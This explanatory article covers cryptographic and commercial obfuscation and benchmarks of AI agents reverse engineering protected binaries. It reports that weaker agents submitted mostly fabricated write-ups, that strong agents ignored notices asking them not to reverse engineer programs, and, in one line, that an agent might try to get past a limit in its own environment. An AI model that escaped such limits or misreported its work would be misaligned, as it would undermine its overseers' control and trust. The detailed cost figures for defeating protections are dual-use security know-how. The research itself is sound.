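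AI is also speeding up the search for weaknesses elsewhere in cryptography. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes an attack that significantly weakens HAWK, a signature scheme designed to resist quantum computers, and a new attack on a reduced version of the AES cipher. Neither attack targets the four assumptions. But people trust such assumptions mainly because years of attempts to break them have failed, and AI models can now make many more attempts.

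### What iO costs

In *Indistinguishability Obfuscation*, Schneier (2020) called the construction a "pretty amazing theoretical result" but thought the press coverage needed some caveats. The main one is how much computation and storage obfuscation can require. In theory, an obfuscator counts as efficient if its running time and output size grow no faster than some fixed power of the program's size, and that power can be large.

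In early constructions reviewed in *A quantum algorithm for one-shot signatures* (2026), the size of the obfuscated program grew roughly as s^10.92, where s is the size of the original. Researchers later reduced this to s^5. For a program of size 1,000, s^5 is a million billion and s^10.92 is more than 10^32, before counting constant factors. According to the review, general-purpose iO still scales as a high power of s, although special versions can be far more efficient when only a small part of the program is secret.

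Researchers have made some parts of the process much faster. In *Diamond iO*, Suegami, Bottazzi and Park (2025) replaced a step that performs a new encryption for every bit of input with simple matrix multiplication. In the paper's latest version, from June 2026, they estimate that this makes the step at least 2^118 (more than 10^35) times faster. The step now takes less than 10^-31 % of the estimated running time, but a decryption step takes nearly all the rest. They describe iO as far from practical, and their scheme relies on a new assumption.

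Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum cryptocurrency network, gave a similar assessment in June 2026. According to Unchained's *Vitalik Buterin calls obfuscation the final boss of cryptography*, he wrote that some schemes with cautious settings would be expected to run for longer than "the lifetime of the universe". He also suggested that researchers and AI tools could now cut the computation required by orders of magnitude, and compared iO to zero-knowledge proofs, which were impractical around 2010 and are now in everyday use. Such a reduction could happen, but much work remains. The 2026 roadmap in PSE's *Machina iO*, a project to make iO practical, aims for obfuscation of at least 64 bits and is marked as 10% complete.

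### A secret that a program can hide

One kind of secret is cheap to hide with tools that every programmer already has. A hash function turns an input of any length into a short fixed-length value. It's quick to compute, but for a good hash function nobody knows a practical way to work backwards from the value to the input. A program can therefore check a password without containing it:

```python
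def unlock(attempt):
    return sha256(attempt) == STORED
```

SHA-256 is a widely used hash function, and `STORED` is the hash of the correct password. Someone who decompiles this program perfectly will learn which hash function it uses and the value of `STORED`, but they will still have to guess the password.

How long this takes depends on how many possibilities there are. A random 40-bit secret has 2^40 possible values, or about 1.1 trillion. At a billion guesses a second, trying them all takes about 18 minutes, and on average the right one turns up halfway through, after about nine minutes. Each extra bit doubles the time:

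| Random secret | Average time at a billion guesses a second | With a million such machines |
|---|---|---|
| 40 bits | 9 minutes | Less than a millisecond |
| 64 bits | 292 years | 2.6 hours |
| 80 bits | 19 million years | 19 years |
| 128 bits | 5.4 × 10^21 years | 5.4 × 10^15 years |

A million machines would still take about 390,000 times the age of the universe to find a 128-bit secret. A better decompiler wouldn't shorten the search. To find the secret faster, an agent would need a flaw in the hash function, a copy of the secret from somewhere else, or a reason to think some guesses are more likely than others.

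The last of these is the usual problem with passwords. The table assumes that every value is equally likely, but people choose names, dates and common words, which an agent can try first. Even random passwords are often too short. There are about 209 billion strings of eight lowercase letters, so an agent would find a random one in less than two minutes on average.

Programmers can also choose a deliberately slow hash function. If each guess takes a tenth of a second, one machine needs about 1,700 years on average to find a 40-bit secret. A million machines would need about 15 hours, so a slow hash helps but doesn't replace a longer secret.

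Black-box obfuscation wouldn't protect a short secret either, because someone with a perfectly obfuscated copy of `unlock` could try as many inputs as they liked, as fast as their computer could run it. If the check ran on a server that allowed one attempt a second, guessing the same 40-bit secret would take about 17,000 years on average.

The theory supports this use of hashing. Cryptographers call a function that returns 1 for exactly one input a point function. *Obfuscation as Instruction Decorrelation* notes that researchers have proved that point functions can be hidden in the black-box sense, as can some evasive functions, which return 0 for so many inputs that guessing an exception is hopeless. These proofs rest on their own assumptions and don't establish that SHA-256 is impossible to reverse; the evidence for that is that many people have tried and failed.

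iO would hide point functions as well. According to *A New Approach to Arguments of Quantum Knowledge* (2025), this follows from sufficiently strong iO together with injective one-way functions, which are easy to compute, hard to reverse, and never give the same output for two different inputs. To see roughly why, compare a program that tests whether x equals the secret with one that tests whether f(x) equals f(secret), where f is such a function. They always give the same answer, so after padding and iO nobody can tell them apart. Only f(secret) has to appear in the second program, so obfuscating the first must hide a random secret too.

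Hashing protects only the secret itself. An agent that can edit the binary could make `unlock` always return true without learning the password. A program can make this edit useless by requiring the password to decrypt something. For example, a programmer could hide the 2001 proof's C by storing a hash of A and a copy of B encrypted under a key derived from A in a separate step. Removing the comparison wouldn't reveal B, because the key isn't in the program. Hiding C became impossible only when it came together with D.

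This works only if the secret comes from outside when the program runs. A program that has to produce the password or key itself must contain everything needed to do so.

### Commercial obfuscation has no such proof

Commercial obfuscators for apps and games are designed to hide whole programs without slowing them too much, but they come with no proof that they meet any of the definitions above. Cryptography Engineering's *Cryptographic obfuscation and ‘unhackable’ software* (2014) describes most practical obfuscation as roadblocks meant to slow reverse engineers until they give up.

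Barak's essay distinguishes well-defined security from "fuzzy" security. A well-defined security claim specifies exactly what an attacker can't do, so people can try to prove it or find a counterexample. For example, a digital signature scheme is secure if even someone who has seen signatures on many messages of their choice can't forge one on a new message. With fuzzy security, an inventor makes vague claims, people rely on the product until somebody breaks it, and the inventor then adjusts it or starts again. Obfuscation was still at this stage when Barak wrote the essay.

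The fake branches from the first section are an example, since a reader only has to notice that x(x − 1) is always even, not solve an established mathematical problem. Once someone has written a tool to recognise the trick, it works on every program that uses the same test. By contrast, an attack on the 2021 construction would have to show that at least one of its four assumptions is false.

Barak also argues that ordinary testing can't make up for the missing definition. Suppose a function for adding numbers is guaranteed only to give the right answer *usually*. If months of testing turn up no errors, it will probably work for ordinary users, because they'll use it much as the testers did. But an attacker looks for cases the testers didn't think of, so the same testing is weak evidence that the function is secure.

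Barak argues that even if all large systems have flaws, one built from well-defined parts can at least become more secure as people find and fix its bugs, while one built from fuzzy parts has no clear standard to converge on. This is a good reason not to rely on commercial obfuscation to protect a secret permanently. It matters less to a game company that wants to delay cheats for the first month after release. Such a company needs to know the work factor, which it can estimate by paying skilled people, or running agents, to attack the protected program and recording how long they take.

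## How agents read compiled programs, compared with people

Defenders have usually judged how unreadable a binary is by how long skilled people need to read it. In 2026, several research groups tested AI agents on the same work. On two small programs without obfuscation, the best agents understood about as much as the best human participants and finished several times faster. Agents scored lower on harder tests, and in the one harder test that included human experts, the experts scored well above the agents.

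### How an agent works through a binary

An agent works in a loop. The language model outputs a command, such as one to list the program's functions, decompile one of them or run the program on a chosen input. Ordinary software carries out the command and adds the result to the model's input. The model uses the result to form or revise a guess about what the code does, then outputs a command to test that guess. The loop ends when the agent submits an answer or reaches a limit on time, money or steps.

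An agent might decompile the discount function from the first section and guess that orders above 4,999 get a tenth off if the second input isn't zero. It could then run the function on 4,999 and 5,000 to see whether the discount starts at 5,000. This check is useful because decompilers make mistakes and models can misread correct output. In CrackMeBench, David and Gervais tell every agent to treat the decompiler's output as a hypothesis.

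People work in much the same way. *Reveree* (Benkraouda, Cai and colleagues, 2026) draws on studies of human reverse engineers to divide the job into stages. An analyst first identifies the file type, surveys the file's functions and text, and finds the branches that matter. The next stage is harder. The analyst has to recognise the algorithm and work out exactly what conditions a valid input must meet. Finally, the analyst writes a script that produces such an input.

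### People with a model as an assistant

In *Decompiling the Synergy*, presented in February 2026, Basque, Doria and colleagues recorded 24 experts and 24 novices as they reverse engineered two programs, each with 26 functions and fewer than 500 lines of source code. RPC is a server that accepts commands over a custom encrypted protocol, and Secrets is a file manager that encrypts its users' files. Both contain deliberate flaws, and participants had to explain in writing how someone could access a file reserved for the administrator. Two graders scored each answer out of eight, with one point for each of seven facts about the program, such as the name of an encryption algorithm, and one for a complete solution.

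Participants read the code in IDA Pro, a commercial tool that comes with the Hex-Rays decompiler, but couldn't run the programs. For one of the two programs, picked at random for each person, they could also ask a language model to summarise a function, suggest names or answer questions. The sessions took place in 2024 and 2025, and the default model was GPT-4o.

Novices scored about 0.04 points a minute without the model and 0.07 with it, which brought them level with the experts. Experts gained almost nothing from the model, and their overall speed hardly changed. With it, they spent less time on four functions that contained standard algorithms but more time on two that were specific to the program.

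The model was good at recognising standard algorithms. It suggested a suitable name for those functions 85% of the time, compared with 66% for people. For other functions, the rates were 57% for the model and 65% for people, a difference that could be due to chance. On the longer functions, the most successful participants consulted the model about half as often as the least successful did. The model also sometimes reported flaws that did not exist, and people spent time investigating them. These results suggest that a model of that period mostly supplied knowledge that experts already had.

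### Agents on the same two programs

*Humans vs. Machines* (Doria, De Rosa and colleagues, October 2026) tested nine models on RPC and Secrets without human help. It reused the recordings of the 48 people and scored the agents on the same seven facts per program.

Each model attempted each program five times. It could choose from 61 IDA Pro tools and, like the people, could read the code but not run it. The prompt described the task without suggesting a strategy, and the commercial models ran in their default modes, without extended reasoning. GPT-5.1 marked the attempts. Three people checked a sample of 200 of its decisions, and their consensus matched 94.5% of them.

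To get a human standard for each program, Doria and colleagues ranked the 48 people by points per minute and took the top ten. They used speed only to choose the ten, and then compared people and agents by points alone. These are the average scores out of seven:

| | RPC | Secrets |
|---|---|---|
| **Ten best people** | 6.7 | 5.5 |
| **Middle 28 people** | 4.2 | 3.3 |
| **Bottom ten people** | 1.7 | 0.7 |
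| GPT-5.5 Pro | 6.8 | 6.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 6.6 | 6.0 |
| Kimi K3 | 6.6 | 6.2 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 3.6 | 2.2 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 3.2 | 3.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2.2 | 3.2 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 0.2 | 2.0 |
| Qwen 3.5 9B | 0.0 | 2.4 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.0 | 2.0 |

GPT-5.5 Pro, Claude Opus 4.8 and Kimi K3 look as good as the ten best people, but each model had only five runs. With so little data, an ordinary statistical test could miss a real difference, so Doria and colleagues used a non-inferiority test. The test assumes that the agent is at least one point worse than the people, and rejects that assumption only if it would make the actual scores very unlikely.

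For example, the three commercial models (GPT-5.5 Pro, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 2.5 Pro) averaged 0.43 points less than the ten people on Secrets. Allowing for chance, the true shortfall could plausibly be as large as 0.92, which is still less than one point, so the group passed. On RPC, the shortfall was 1.5 points and could plausibly be as large as 2.21, so the group failed, mainly because of Gemini's low score.

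When models were tested one at a time, only GPT-5.5 Pro, Claude Opus 4.8 and Kimi K3 passed on both programs. Kimi K3 is open-weight, so anyone with enough hardware can download and run it. A model that passes is probably no more than one point behind these ten people, who included students and researchers as well as professionals. It would not necessarily match every expert on every program.

The three models took about 11 minutes on each program. The top ten people averaged 75 minutes on RPC and 47 on Secrets. The RPC figure is odd, because speed helped decide who was in the top ten, yet all 48 people averaged about 68 minutes. Even if the figure is far off, the agents would still be much faster.

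The top ten may also have had help, because about half of the 48 people had the assistant on each program and the ranking included those people. If anything, this makes the agents' result a little more impressive.

Other features of the test favoured the agents. Naming standard algorithms earns three of the seven points on RPC and two on Secrets, and even the older models were good at that. Averaging 6.6 on RPC still requires finding most of the other facts, including the weakness in how the server creates the administrator's password. The programs and their source code were also public before some of the models finished training, so those models could have seen them, but the scoring questions and the human write-ups weren't public.

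Agents now did on their own a task that experts had done no better with GPT-4o's help. Better models are only part of the explanation, because the way the models worked also changed. GPT-4o mostly answered questions about one function at a time, while an agent could look through the whole program and decide what to read next.

### Broad reading and few second looks

The best agents and the best people saw about the same share of each program, but they moved through it very differently. Doria and colleagues compared the three strongest models with the ten strongest people who had worked without the assistant. These are the medians:

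| | RPC: agents | RPC: people | Secrets: agents | Secrets: people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Functions seen at least once | 96% | 93% | 88% | 94% |
| Moves that jumped to an unconnected function at another level | 82% | 7% | 74% | 31% |
| Function views that were repeat visits | 8% | 86% | 6% | 77% |

People tended to follow the program's structure, moving from a function to its callers or the functions it calls, and they kept returning to code they had already read. The agents jumped around the program, fetched most of it and seldom looked at anything twice, a pattern Doria and colleagues call greedy fetching.

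Memory probably explains much of the difference. Once an agent has fetched a function, the text can stay in the model's context for the rest of the run. People forget details and have to look again, so they rename functions and add comments as they go. The agents also had tools for renaming and commenting, but never used them in the best runs.

For people, adding names, types and comments seems to be part of understanding the program. Basque and colleagues found that participants who worked out more of these themselves tended to score higher, while names supplied by the assistant had no such link with the score. The researchers suspect that choosing a name helps because it makes the reader commit to a guess about what the function does.

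Large programs are hard for people to reverse engineer partly because nobody can keep thousands of functions in mind. A defender who relies on program size is exploiting a human limit that an agent doesn't share, at least while the relevant code fits in the model's context window.

Doria and colleagues also measured how much the information lost in compilation matters to a strong agent. They changed the decompiling tool so that it returned the original source code, including names, and left everything else the same. The three strongest models then read far fewer of the functions, on average 65% instead of 89% in RPC and 33% instead of 73% in Secrets. Their scores rose by only 0.27 points in RPC and 0.07 in Secrets.

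On these two programs, the best agents read more when they didn't have the source code, but they understood the programs almost as well. They were already scoring at least six out of seven, so there was little room for improvement. Still, this is close to the case Anderson described, where λ, the extra difficulty of working without the source, has almost disappeared.

### Giving weaker models the whole program

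The other six models did much worse, and some barely used the tools. Seventeen runs scored zero. In 12 of these, the agent made at most two useful requests before submitting a full write-up that was mostly fabricated.

To test how much the tools had lowered the models' scores, Doria and colleagues removed them and put the entire decompiled program in the prompt. The six open-weight models gained an average of 2.73 points on RPC and 1.37 on Secrets. Gemma 4 31B, which is small enough to run on a single graphics processor, went from 3.2 to 6.8 on RPC with IDA's decompilation and scored a perfect 7.0 with Ghidra's. On Secrets, no model both improved reliably and reached the human standard.

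The original source code, fetched through the usual tools, helped less than the full decompiled program. Across all nine models, the source code added 0.80 points on RPC and 0.58 on Secrets, while the decompiled program added 2.09 and 0.84. Weaker models apparently had more trouble finding and assembling the code than reading it without names. But the two experiments differ in several ways, so comparing them doesn't cleanly separate these causes.

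Full text didn't help every model. The commercial models showed no reliable gain as a group, and GPT-5.5 Pro and Kimi K3 did worse on Secrets when they got the output of r2dec, another decompiler, instead of tools. Complete disassembly also gave no reliable improvement overall, so the form of the text matters as well as the amount.

A low score from one set-up is weak evidence that a model can't read a binary. With the standard tools, Gemma seemed unable to understand most of RPC, but it got full marks without extra training when it received the same code in a different way.

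### Programs too long to read at once

A model's context window is the limit on how much text it can work with at a time, including its instructions, everything the tools have returned and its own earlier output. It is measured in tokens, which are short pieces of text, often a word or part of one. RPC and Secrets came nowhere near this limit, and models with windows of a million tokens or more finished with less than 6% of the window in use.

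Real software is often much longer. Doria and colleagues collected 4,000 binaries, 1,000 each from Windows applications, Windows system files, Linux applications and Linux system files. They decompiled each one in full and counted the tokens. Even for models with context windows of at least a million tokens, the decompiled code was too long to fit for 1.9% of the Linux system files and 39.1% of the Windows applications, with the other groups in between. Models that run on a single graphics processor have smaller windows, and for them the share of Windows applications that didn't fit reached 66.6%. Disassembly takes up about twice as much space as decompiled code, so an agent without a usable decompilation fills its context window sooner.

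An agent may still be able to reverse engineer a program that doesn't fit in its context window. Like a person, an agent looking for a licence check doesn't need to read the code that draws the menus. But it has to find the relevant part first, and greedy fetching is a poor way to search a program with thousands of functions.

The obvious workaround is to split the program into pieces and read them one after another. Radey and colleagues point out that this breaks up long chains of behaviour that run through the whole program, and that a piece may use functions or variables from elsewhere. Reading everything can also be expensive. In a study they cite, each of five models used between 100 and 500 million tokens to compare versions of 104 binaries, or roughly one to five million per binary, even after the researchers had removed the parts that matched exactly.

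Programs that do fit may still be too hard for a model to understand. The experiment with 4,000 binaries didn't test this, because it measured only their length. Doria and colleagues also filtered out software with packers or frameworks that hide the real code.

RPC and Secrets also don't show how an agent would cope with a hundred times as much code or with code designed to resist analysis, although most participants (81%) agreed that the programs were representative of real software. Basque and colleagues left out conventional obfuscation and self-modifying code because participants had to solve the programs by reading alone. Vals AI, whose *SRE Bench* (2026) leaderboard uses larger programs that average about 16,900 lines, warns that skill measured on isolated small programs doesn't extrapolate.

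### A wider gap on cryptographic programs

Human experts did much better than agents on *CREBench*, a test from April 2026 (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026). *CREBench* has 432 small programs built from 48 encryption algorithms, with three ways of storing the key and three levels of difficulty. Each program encrypts whatever the user enters and compares the result with a stored value. A solver can earn 25 points each for naming the algorithm, finding the key, rewriting the encryption in Python and recovering the correct input.

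GPT-5.4 scored highest of the eight models Chen and colleagues tested, averaging 64.03 points when they counted the best of three attempts. It recovered the correct input in 59% of cases. A team of three experts, one with more than 20 years of experience, averaged 92.19 points.

These two scores come from different sets of programs. The experts worked only on 48 programs at the hardest level, where the numbers that identify each algorithm are disguised, while GPT-5.4's average includes the easier levels. All the models scored lower as difficulty increased, so the gap on the same programs would probably be wider than 28 points. However, the experts had up to two hours per program and could look things up online but couldn't ask a language model. The agents had at most 30 steps and 600,000 tokens, though in early trials they rarely succeeded beyond that token limit.

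The software around the model mattered too. On the hardest combination of settings, GPT-5.4 averaged 32.77 on its first attempt with the agent Chen and colleagues built, and 45.29 with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Refusals made little difference, since GPT-5.4 declined to continue in only 9 of 1,041 attempts and none of the other models refused explicitly.

Many of the agents' errors came from settling on a familiar answer too soon. GPT-5.4-mini wrongly identified an algorithm as AES, the most widely used modern cipher, 306 times. Several of the algorithms it mistook for AES do have a similar overall structure, but the model missed the details that distinguish them. The experts also found it harder to name the algorithm than to find the key, because some of the ciphers are obscure.

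GPT-5.5 Pro, Claude Opus 4.8 and Kimi K3 weren't among the eight models, so the result doesn't conflict with the later one on RPC and Secrets. The closest thing to an update is CrackMeBench (David and Gervais, May 2026), which has no human scores. It includes 12 purpose-built programs, each with only 17 to 54 lines of source code. With five minutes and three submissions per program, GPT-5.5 solved 11 of them, Claude Opus 4.7 solved 7 and Kimi K2 solved 5. On eight puzzles taken from public collections, GPT-5.5 solved three and the other models solved fewer.

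### Where agents get stuck

In *Reveree* (September 2026), Benkraouda and colleagues tested nine Claude and GPT-5 models on 88 public reverse-engineering puzzles. They recorded which stages each run completed, since a score alone doesn't show what went wrong. Claude Opus 4.7 solved the most puzzles, at 62%. Larger and newer models weren't reliably better. GPT-5.4, for example, solved fewer than the original GPT-5.

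On the harder of two collections, successful and unsuccessful runs started out much alike. They separated when the agent had to recognise the algorithm:

| Stage completed | Solved runs | Unsolved runs |
|---|---|---|
| Understood the relevant branches | 54% | 54% |
| Recognised the algorithm | 76% | 46% |
| Worked out the conditions for a valid input | 49% | 19% |
| Built a script to find the answer | 81% | 54% |

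A language model judged the first three of these stages without knowing whether the run had succeeded. In a sample of 15 runs, 88% of its judgements about understanding matched a human expert's. Some agents solved a puzzle without completing every stage, so fewer than half of the successful runs had worked out the conditions.

Successful agents tended to move on from reading the code to writing a script, while failing agents repeated commands and analysed the same program again. The people who did best in the study by Doria and colleagues re-read code constantly, but for an agent, re-reading often seems to be a sign that the run is stuck.

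Agents given more resources still failed most of the puzzles they had failed before. Raising the budget from $3 to $5 per puzzle let Opus 4.7 solve 14% of its earlier failures, and other changes, such as more planning rounds or an instruction not to give up, led to solutions for between 10% and 15%. Benkraouda and colleagues conclude that the agents lacked skill, not resources. The figures suggest that small increases don't help much, especially since each model made only one attempt at first and might have solved some of the puzzles on a second try without the changes. But an extra $2 per puzzle isn't a strong test of what a determined attacker could achieve by spending more.

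Successful runs were usually quick. About 70% of all solutions came within two minutes and 85% within five. On the harder collection, the median successful run took 1.9 minutes and the median failure 12.2. The budget cut off some longer runs that might have succeeded, so these times partly reflect the set-up. Even so, they show that average time is a poor measure of work factor for agents, because a program that most runs fail to solve may still be solved within minutes by a run that recognises the algorithm.

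Some of the solutions may have come from memory. Benkraouda and colleagues asked the models for the answers after giving them only the written descriptions of the puzzles. Opus 4.7 reproduced the exact answers to 7.4% of the puzzles in the easier collection, which comes from a competition for school students, but no model reproduced any from the harder collection. The researchers then changed the names of puzzles that each model had already solved. On the harder collection, Opus 4.7 failed about 8% of the renamed puzzles and GPT-5 failed 30%. The researchers did not rerun the puzzles under their original names for comparison, so some of those failures could be ordinary variation between runs.

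A private program removes most of this advantage, because no model can have read its source code or a published solution. For DAPLab's *SRE-Bench*, specialists wrote 19 programs from scratch and added protections to many of the resulting binaries. The best of five models fully solved 31.5% of the binaries.

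## What obfuscation costs an agent

The 31.5% that DAPLab reported was the best SRE-Bench result in August 2026. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra has since fully solved 82.3% of the binaries for which it gave a gradable answer, and about half of those were heavily protected against reverse engineering.

The cost of having an agent read a protected program is easy to measure because every run has a price. One 2026 test measured it on a single small program with many kinds of protection, and SRE-Bench measured it on much larger programs.

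### What the protections are for

Most obfuscation techniques hide one of four things.

Scrambled control flow hides the order in which code runs. In the discount function, a reader can see one test lead to another and then to the division. An obfuscator can cut the function into blocks and have a central switch choose which block runs next, so the layout no longer shows this order.

Disguised arithmetic hides what a calculation does. For example, a + b always equals (a XOR b) + 2 × (a AND b), where XOR and AND compare two numbers bit by bit. For 5 and 3, this gives 6 + 2 × 1 = 8. An obfuscator can apply many such rewrites until one addition fills a page. It can also hide fixed numbers, such as the 4,999 in the discount test, by making the program calculate them as it runs.

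A custom virtual machine hides a program's instructions. The obfuscator invents an instruction set for an imaginary processor, translates the program into it, and adds an interpreter to run the result. An ordinary decompiler can produce readable code for the interpreter but not for the program it runs.

An encrypted program decrypts itself while it runs, either all at once or a piece at a time. Someone who examines only the file sees the decryption code and a block of random-looking bytes.

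Protected programs often combine several of these with anti-tamper protection, such as a check for an attached debugger.

### Twenty-two versions of one small program

Elastic Security Labs' *The Cost of Understanding* describes a one-week project from April 2026 that tested Claude Opus 4.6 against these protections. The test program asks for an eight-character password, scrambles it in four rounds and compares the result with eight stored bytes. The password isn't in the binary, but each scrambling step is reversible, so anyone who fully understands the code can work out the password.

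The researchers used Tigress, an academic obfuscator, to compile the program in 22 ways. They gave each version to a fresh copy of Opus, along with the IDA Pro decompiler and a Linux machine for writing scripts. The agent had to solve the problem by static analysis, without running the program. Another copy of Opus supervised and scored the runs. It could extend promising runs, and it stopped those that were repeating themselves or had started guessing.

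Two runs hung before producing a result. These are the other 20:

| Protection | Versions graded | Solved | Cost of each solved run |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 | $0.43 |
| One transformation | 6 | 4 | $0.47 to $6.00 |
| Two transformations | 6 | 3 | $1.08 to $3.85 |
| Heavy layering | 7 | 0 | – |

The eight successes include the unprotected version, so Opus got through 7 of the 19 protected ones.

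Some protections cost the agent far more than others. Disguised arithmetic added only four cents to the cost of a run, while scrambled control flow tripled the cost to $1.27. A custom virtual machine raised it to $6.00 and increased the time from about two minutes for the unprotected version to 25 minutes.

Opus failed on all four versions with encrypted code. When encryption was the only protection, Opus found the structures that contained the algorithm but not the numbers it needed to recover the password. These four failures are weak evidence of how well an agent would do if it could run the program and watch the code decrypt itself.

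One of the heavily layered versions put a virtual machine inside another. Elastic Security Labs compares this to a Game Boy Advance emulator running inside a PlayStation emulator. Opus worked out the outer machine but used most of its budget doing so.

The researchers then rebuilt six of the protected versions that Opus had solved, using the most aggressive settings in Tigress. Opus solved all six, but the total cost rose by half, from $14.14 to $21.24. Most of the increase came from the version that combined scrambled control flow with disguised arithmetic, which cost 4.5 times as much as before and took 35 minutes instead of eight. The researchers think this is because scrambling makes functions much longer, while the parts of a Tigress virtual machine stay small and easy to analyse. The version with only a virtual machine became slightly cheaper to solve, probably because of variation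 between runs, since the results show only one run per version and setting.

Elastic Security Labs, which also used the project to build its own protections against language models, concludes that obfuscation still works against automated systems that must process many files cheaply. It expects obfuscation to protect less against someone who can concentrate on one file. The supervisor stopped ten of the 12 unsuccessful runs, four of them at about two or three dollars, although one successful run cost six. Some of the stopped runs might have succeeded with more money.

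An agent trying to get past a limit in its own environment is more like the person with one file, because it may have only one binary to read and a whole night to read it.

### How SRE-Bench works

The Tigress program is a few dozen lines long, while the 19 private programs in SRE-Bench average 16,900 lines. Specialists spent more than 5,000 hours developing those 19 programs. Columbia University's DAPLab worked on the benchmark with Vals AI and UC Berkeley.

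Sixteen of the programs are C, C++, Rust and Go versions of a network client, a game, a file compressor and an imitation of malware. The developers compiled each one without protection in eight ways, covering every combination of three choices: whether to optimise the code, whether to strip the names, and whether to copy the libraries into the binary. They also made eight protected versions of each, for a total of 256 binaries. Three firmware programs (software built into a device), each compiled in two ways, bring the total to 262.

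Each binary comes with six tasks, so there are 1,572 tasks in all. Most of them require the agent to produce something that works:

- For the network client, the agent writes its own client and has to get as far as it can through an encrypted exchange with a live server.
- The compressor comes without a decompressor. The agent writes one and has to restore six archives exactly.
- The game contains six hidden behaviours that never occur in normal play. The agent submits a list of moves that triggers them.
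- The malware is harmless, but it leaves traces like those of real malware. The agent writes a tool that removes the traces without damaging other files.
- For the firmware, the agent has to gain control of a simulated device in six stages.

The developers built 44 protection mechanisms and combined them into eight packages. According to Vals AI, more than half of the protections have no public implementation, so an agent can't rely on a published method for removing them. All eight packages encrypt the program in small pieces, check it for changes and run some of its loading code on a custom virtual machine. They differ, for example, in whether the program decrypts everything at the start and whether it needs a key from a licence server.

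The developers assume that the analyst has full control of the machine and can eventually see any code that runs on it. They designed the packages to make analysis harder in steps, so the useful question is how much work each model has to do to analyze them.

### Large programs and unfamiliar ones

Before looking at protection, it helps to know what makes an unprotected binary hard for an agent. The developers gave two models the same kind of compression task with three different programs. Each program came in the same eight unprotected builds:

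| Program | GPT-5.6 Sol solved | Average cost | GPT-5.5 solved | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small and new, about 1,100 lines | 8 of 8 | $0.90 | 8 of 8 | $1.60 |
| Existing compressor with about 200 lines changed | 8 of 8 | $2.19 | 8 of 8 | $2.78 |
| SRE-Bench compressor, large and new | 7 of 8 | $31.45 | 3 of 8 | $24.37 |

The models averaged 11 minutes or less on each of the first two programs, but more than an hour and a half on the third. Being new to the models didn't by itself make a program hard. A full-sized program wasn't hard either when most of its source code was public, because the models could recognise much of it. The SRE-Bench compressor combines several modified algorithms, so its complexity probably added to the difficulty caused by its length.

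This is a problem for developers who rely on the size of their software to hide a small secret. Commercial programs often include a lot of open-source code. If an agent can recognise and skip that code, the unfamiliar part may be no longer than the small compressor.

Choices made during compilation had little effect on the best models. Stripping names from unprotected binaries cut the scores of the four weakest models by 50% to 71%, and those of GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Opus 5 by 10% to 15%. Astra scored about 5.4 out of 6 with or without names. Optimisation and copied-in libraries make reverse engineering harder for people, but they made almost no difference to the four strongest models.

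### Protected binaries in the public setting

The developers tested models in two settings, and scores from one aren't interchangeable with scores from the other. In the public setting, they tested eight models with any available cybersecurity safeguards switched on. All eight ran in the same simple agent software at their highest reasoning effort, with a limit of 500 steps and six hours per binary.

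In this table, a point is one completed task, and a binary counts as solved only if the agent completed all six:

| Model | Binaries graded | Fully solved | Cost per point, unprotected | Cost per point, protected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 181 | 82.3% | $2.15 | $3.18 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 254 | 31.5% | $6.52 | $22.39 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 223 | 26.9% | $6.93 | $105.79 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 256 | 12.5% | $7.22 | $66.98 |
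| GPT-5.5 | 262 | 3.8% | $11.02 | $138.54 |
| Grok 4.5 | 218 | 0.9% | $18.56 | $654.31 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 262 | 0.8% | $0.34 | $6.77 |
| GLM-5.2 | 262 | 0% | $79.51 | No points |

The percentages leave out runs that ended without a gradable answer. Astra had 81 of these, mostly because it refused. If they counted as failures, it would have solved 57% of all 262 binaries.

To isolate the effect of protection, the developers compared the protected binaries with unprotected ones compiled in the same way. GPT-5.6 Sol's average fell from 4.69 to 2.50 tasks out of six. Fable 5.1's fell from 5.33, the second-highest unprotected score, to 0.32. Astra's fell by only 0.10, to 5.73. Each model's unprotected average comes from at most 16 binaries, so a difference as small as Astra's could easily be chance.

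Astra did pay more for protected programs, at 1.5 times as much per point. For all six points, that works out at about $19 instead of $13, so 44 mechanisms and a large share of specialist effort added roughly $6 to the price of a binary. (The cost figures compare all protected binaries with all unprotected ones, not only those compiled in the same way.)

Cost per point can mislead when a model earns very few points. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash had a low cost per point on protected binaries, but it earned only 10 of a possible 768 points, and paying for more attempts might not have produced many more.

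The weaker packages made some difference to GPT-5.6 Sol. It averaged about 3.1 tasks when the program decrypted itself all at once and 2.1 when it decrypted pieces as it needed them. Astra scored between 5.25 and 6.00 on every package, including the four that fetch a key from a licence server. A server can withhold the key, but once the key is sent, it has to be in the memory of the machine that runs the program.

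Vals AI compared each run's cost with its score and found that the most expensive runs were mostly on protected binaries that the agent never solved, so a high cost doesn't indicate that an agent is close to an answer. Among the eight models, GPT-5.6 Sol averaged $42.50 per binary and Astra averaged $13.50.

The developers also tried adding harmless notices, visible in several places, that asked the reader not to reverse engineer the protected programs. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.8 recognised in a single step that the notices did nothing. In one case, a notice helped the agent find the protected code. The developers now leave the notices out by default.

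### Without safeguards or a budget limit

In the unconstrained setting, the developers removed the safeguards and budget limits. OpenAI's models ran in Codex and Anthropic's in Claude Code, the companies' own coding agents. At maximum effort, each model made four attempts at every binary. The whole evaluation took 16,768 attempts and would have cost about $566,000 at customer prices.

These are the percentages of binaries fully solved:

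| Model | Unprotected, one attempt | Protected, one attempt | All, one attempt | All, within four attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 88.7% | 86.7% | 88.0% | 99.2% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 85.2% | 78.1% | 82.1% | 98.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Cyber | 63.9% | 47.7% | 56.8% | 72.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 63.5% | 46.9% | 55.9% | 68.7% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 53.9% | 51.8% | 53.9% | 61.8% |

The protected column is the average across the eight packages. The unprotected column includes every kind of build, so the difference between the columns only roughly measures the effect of protection.

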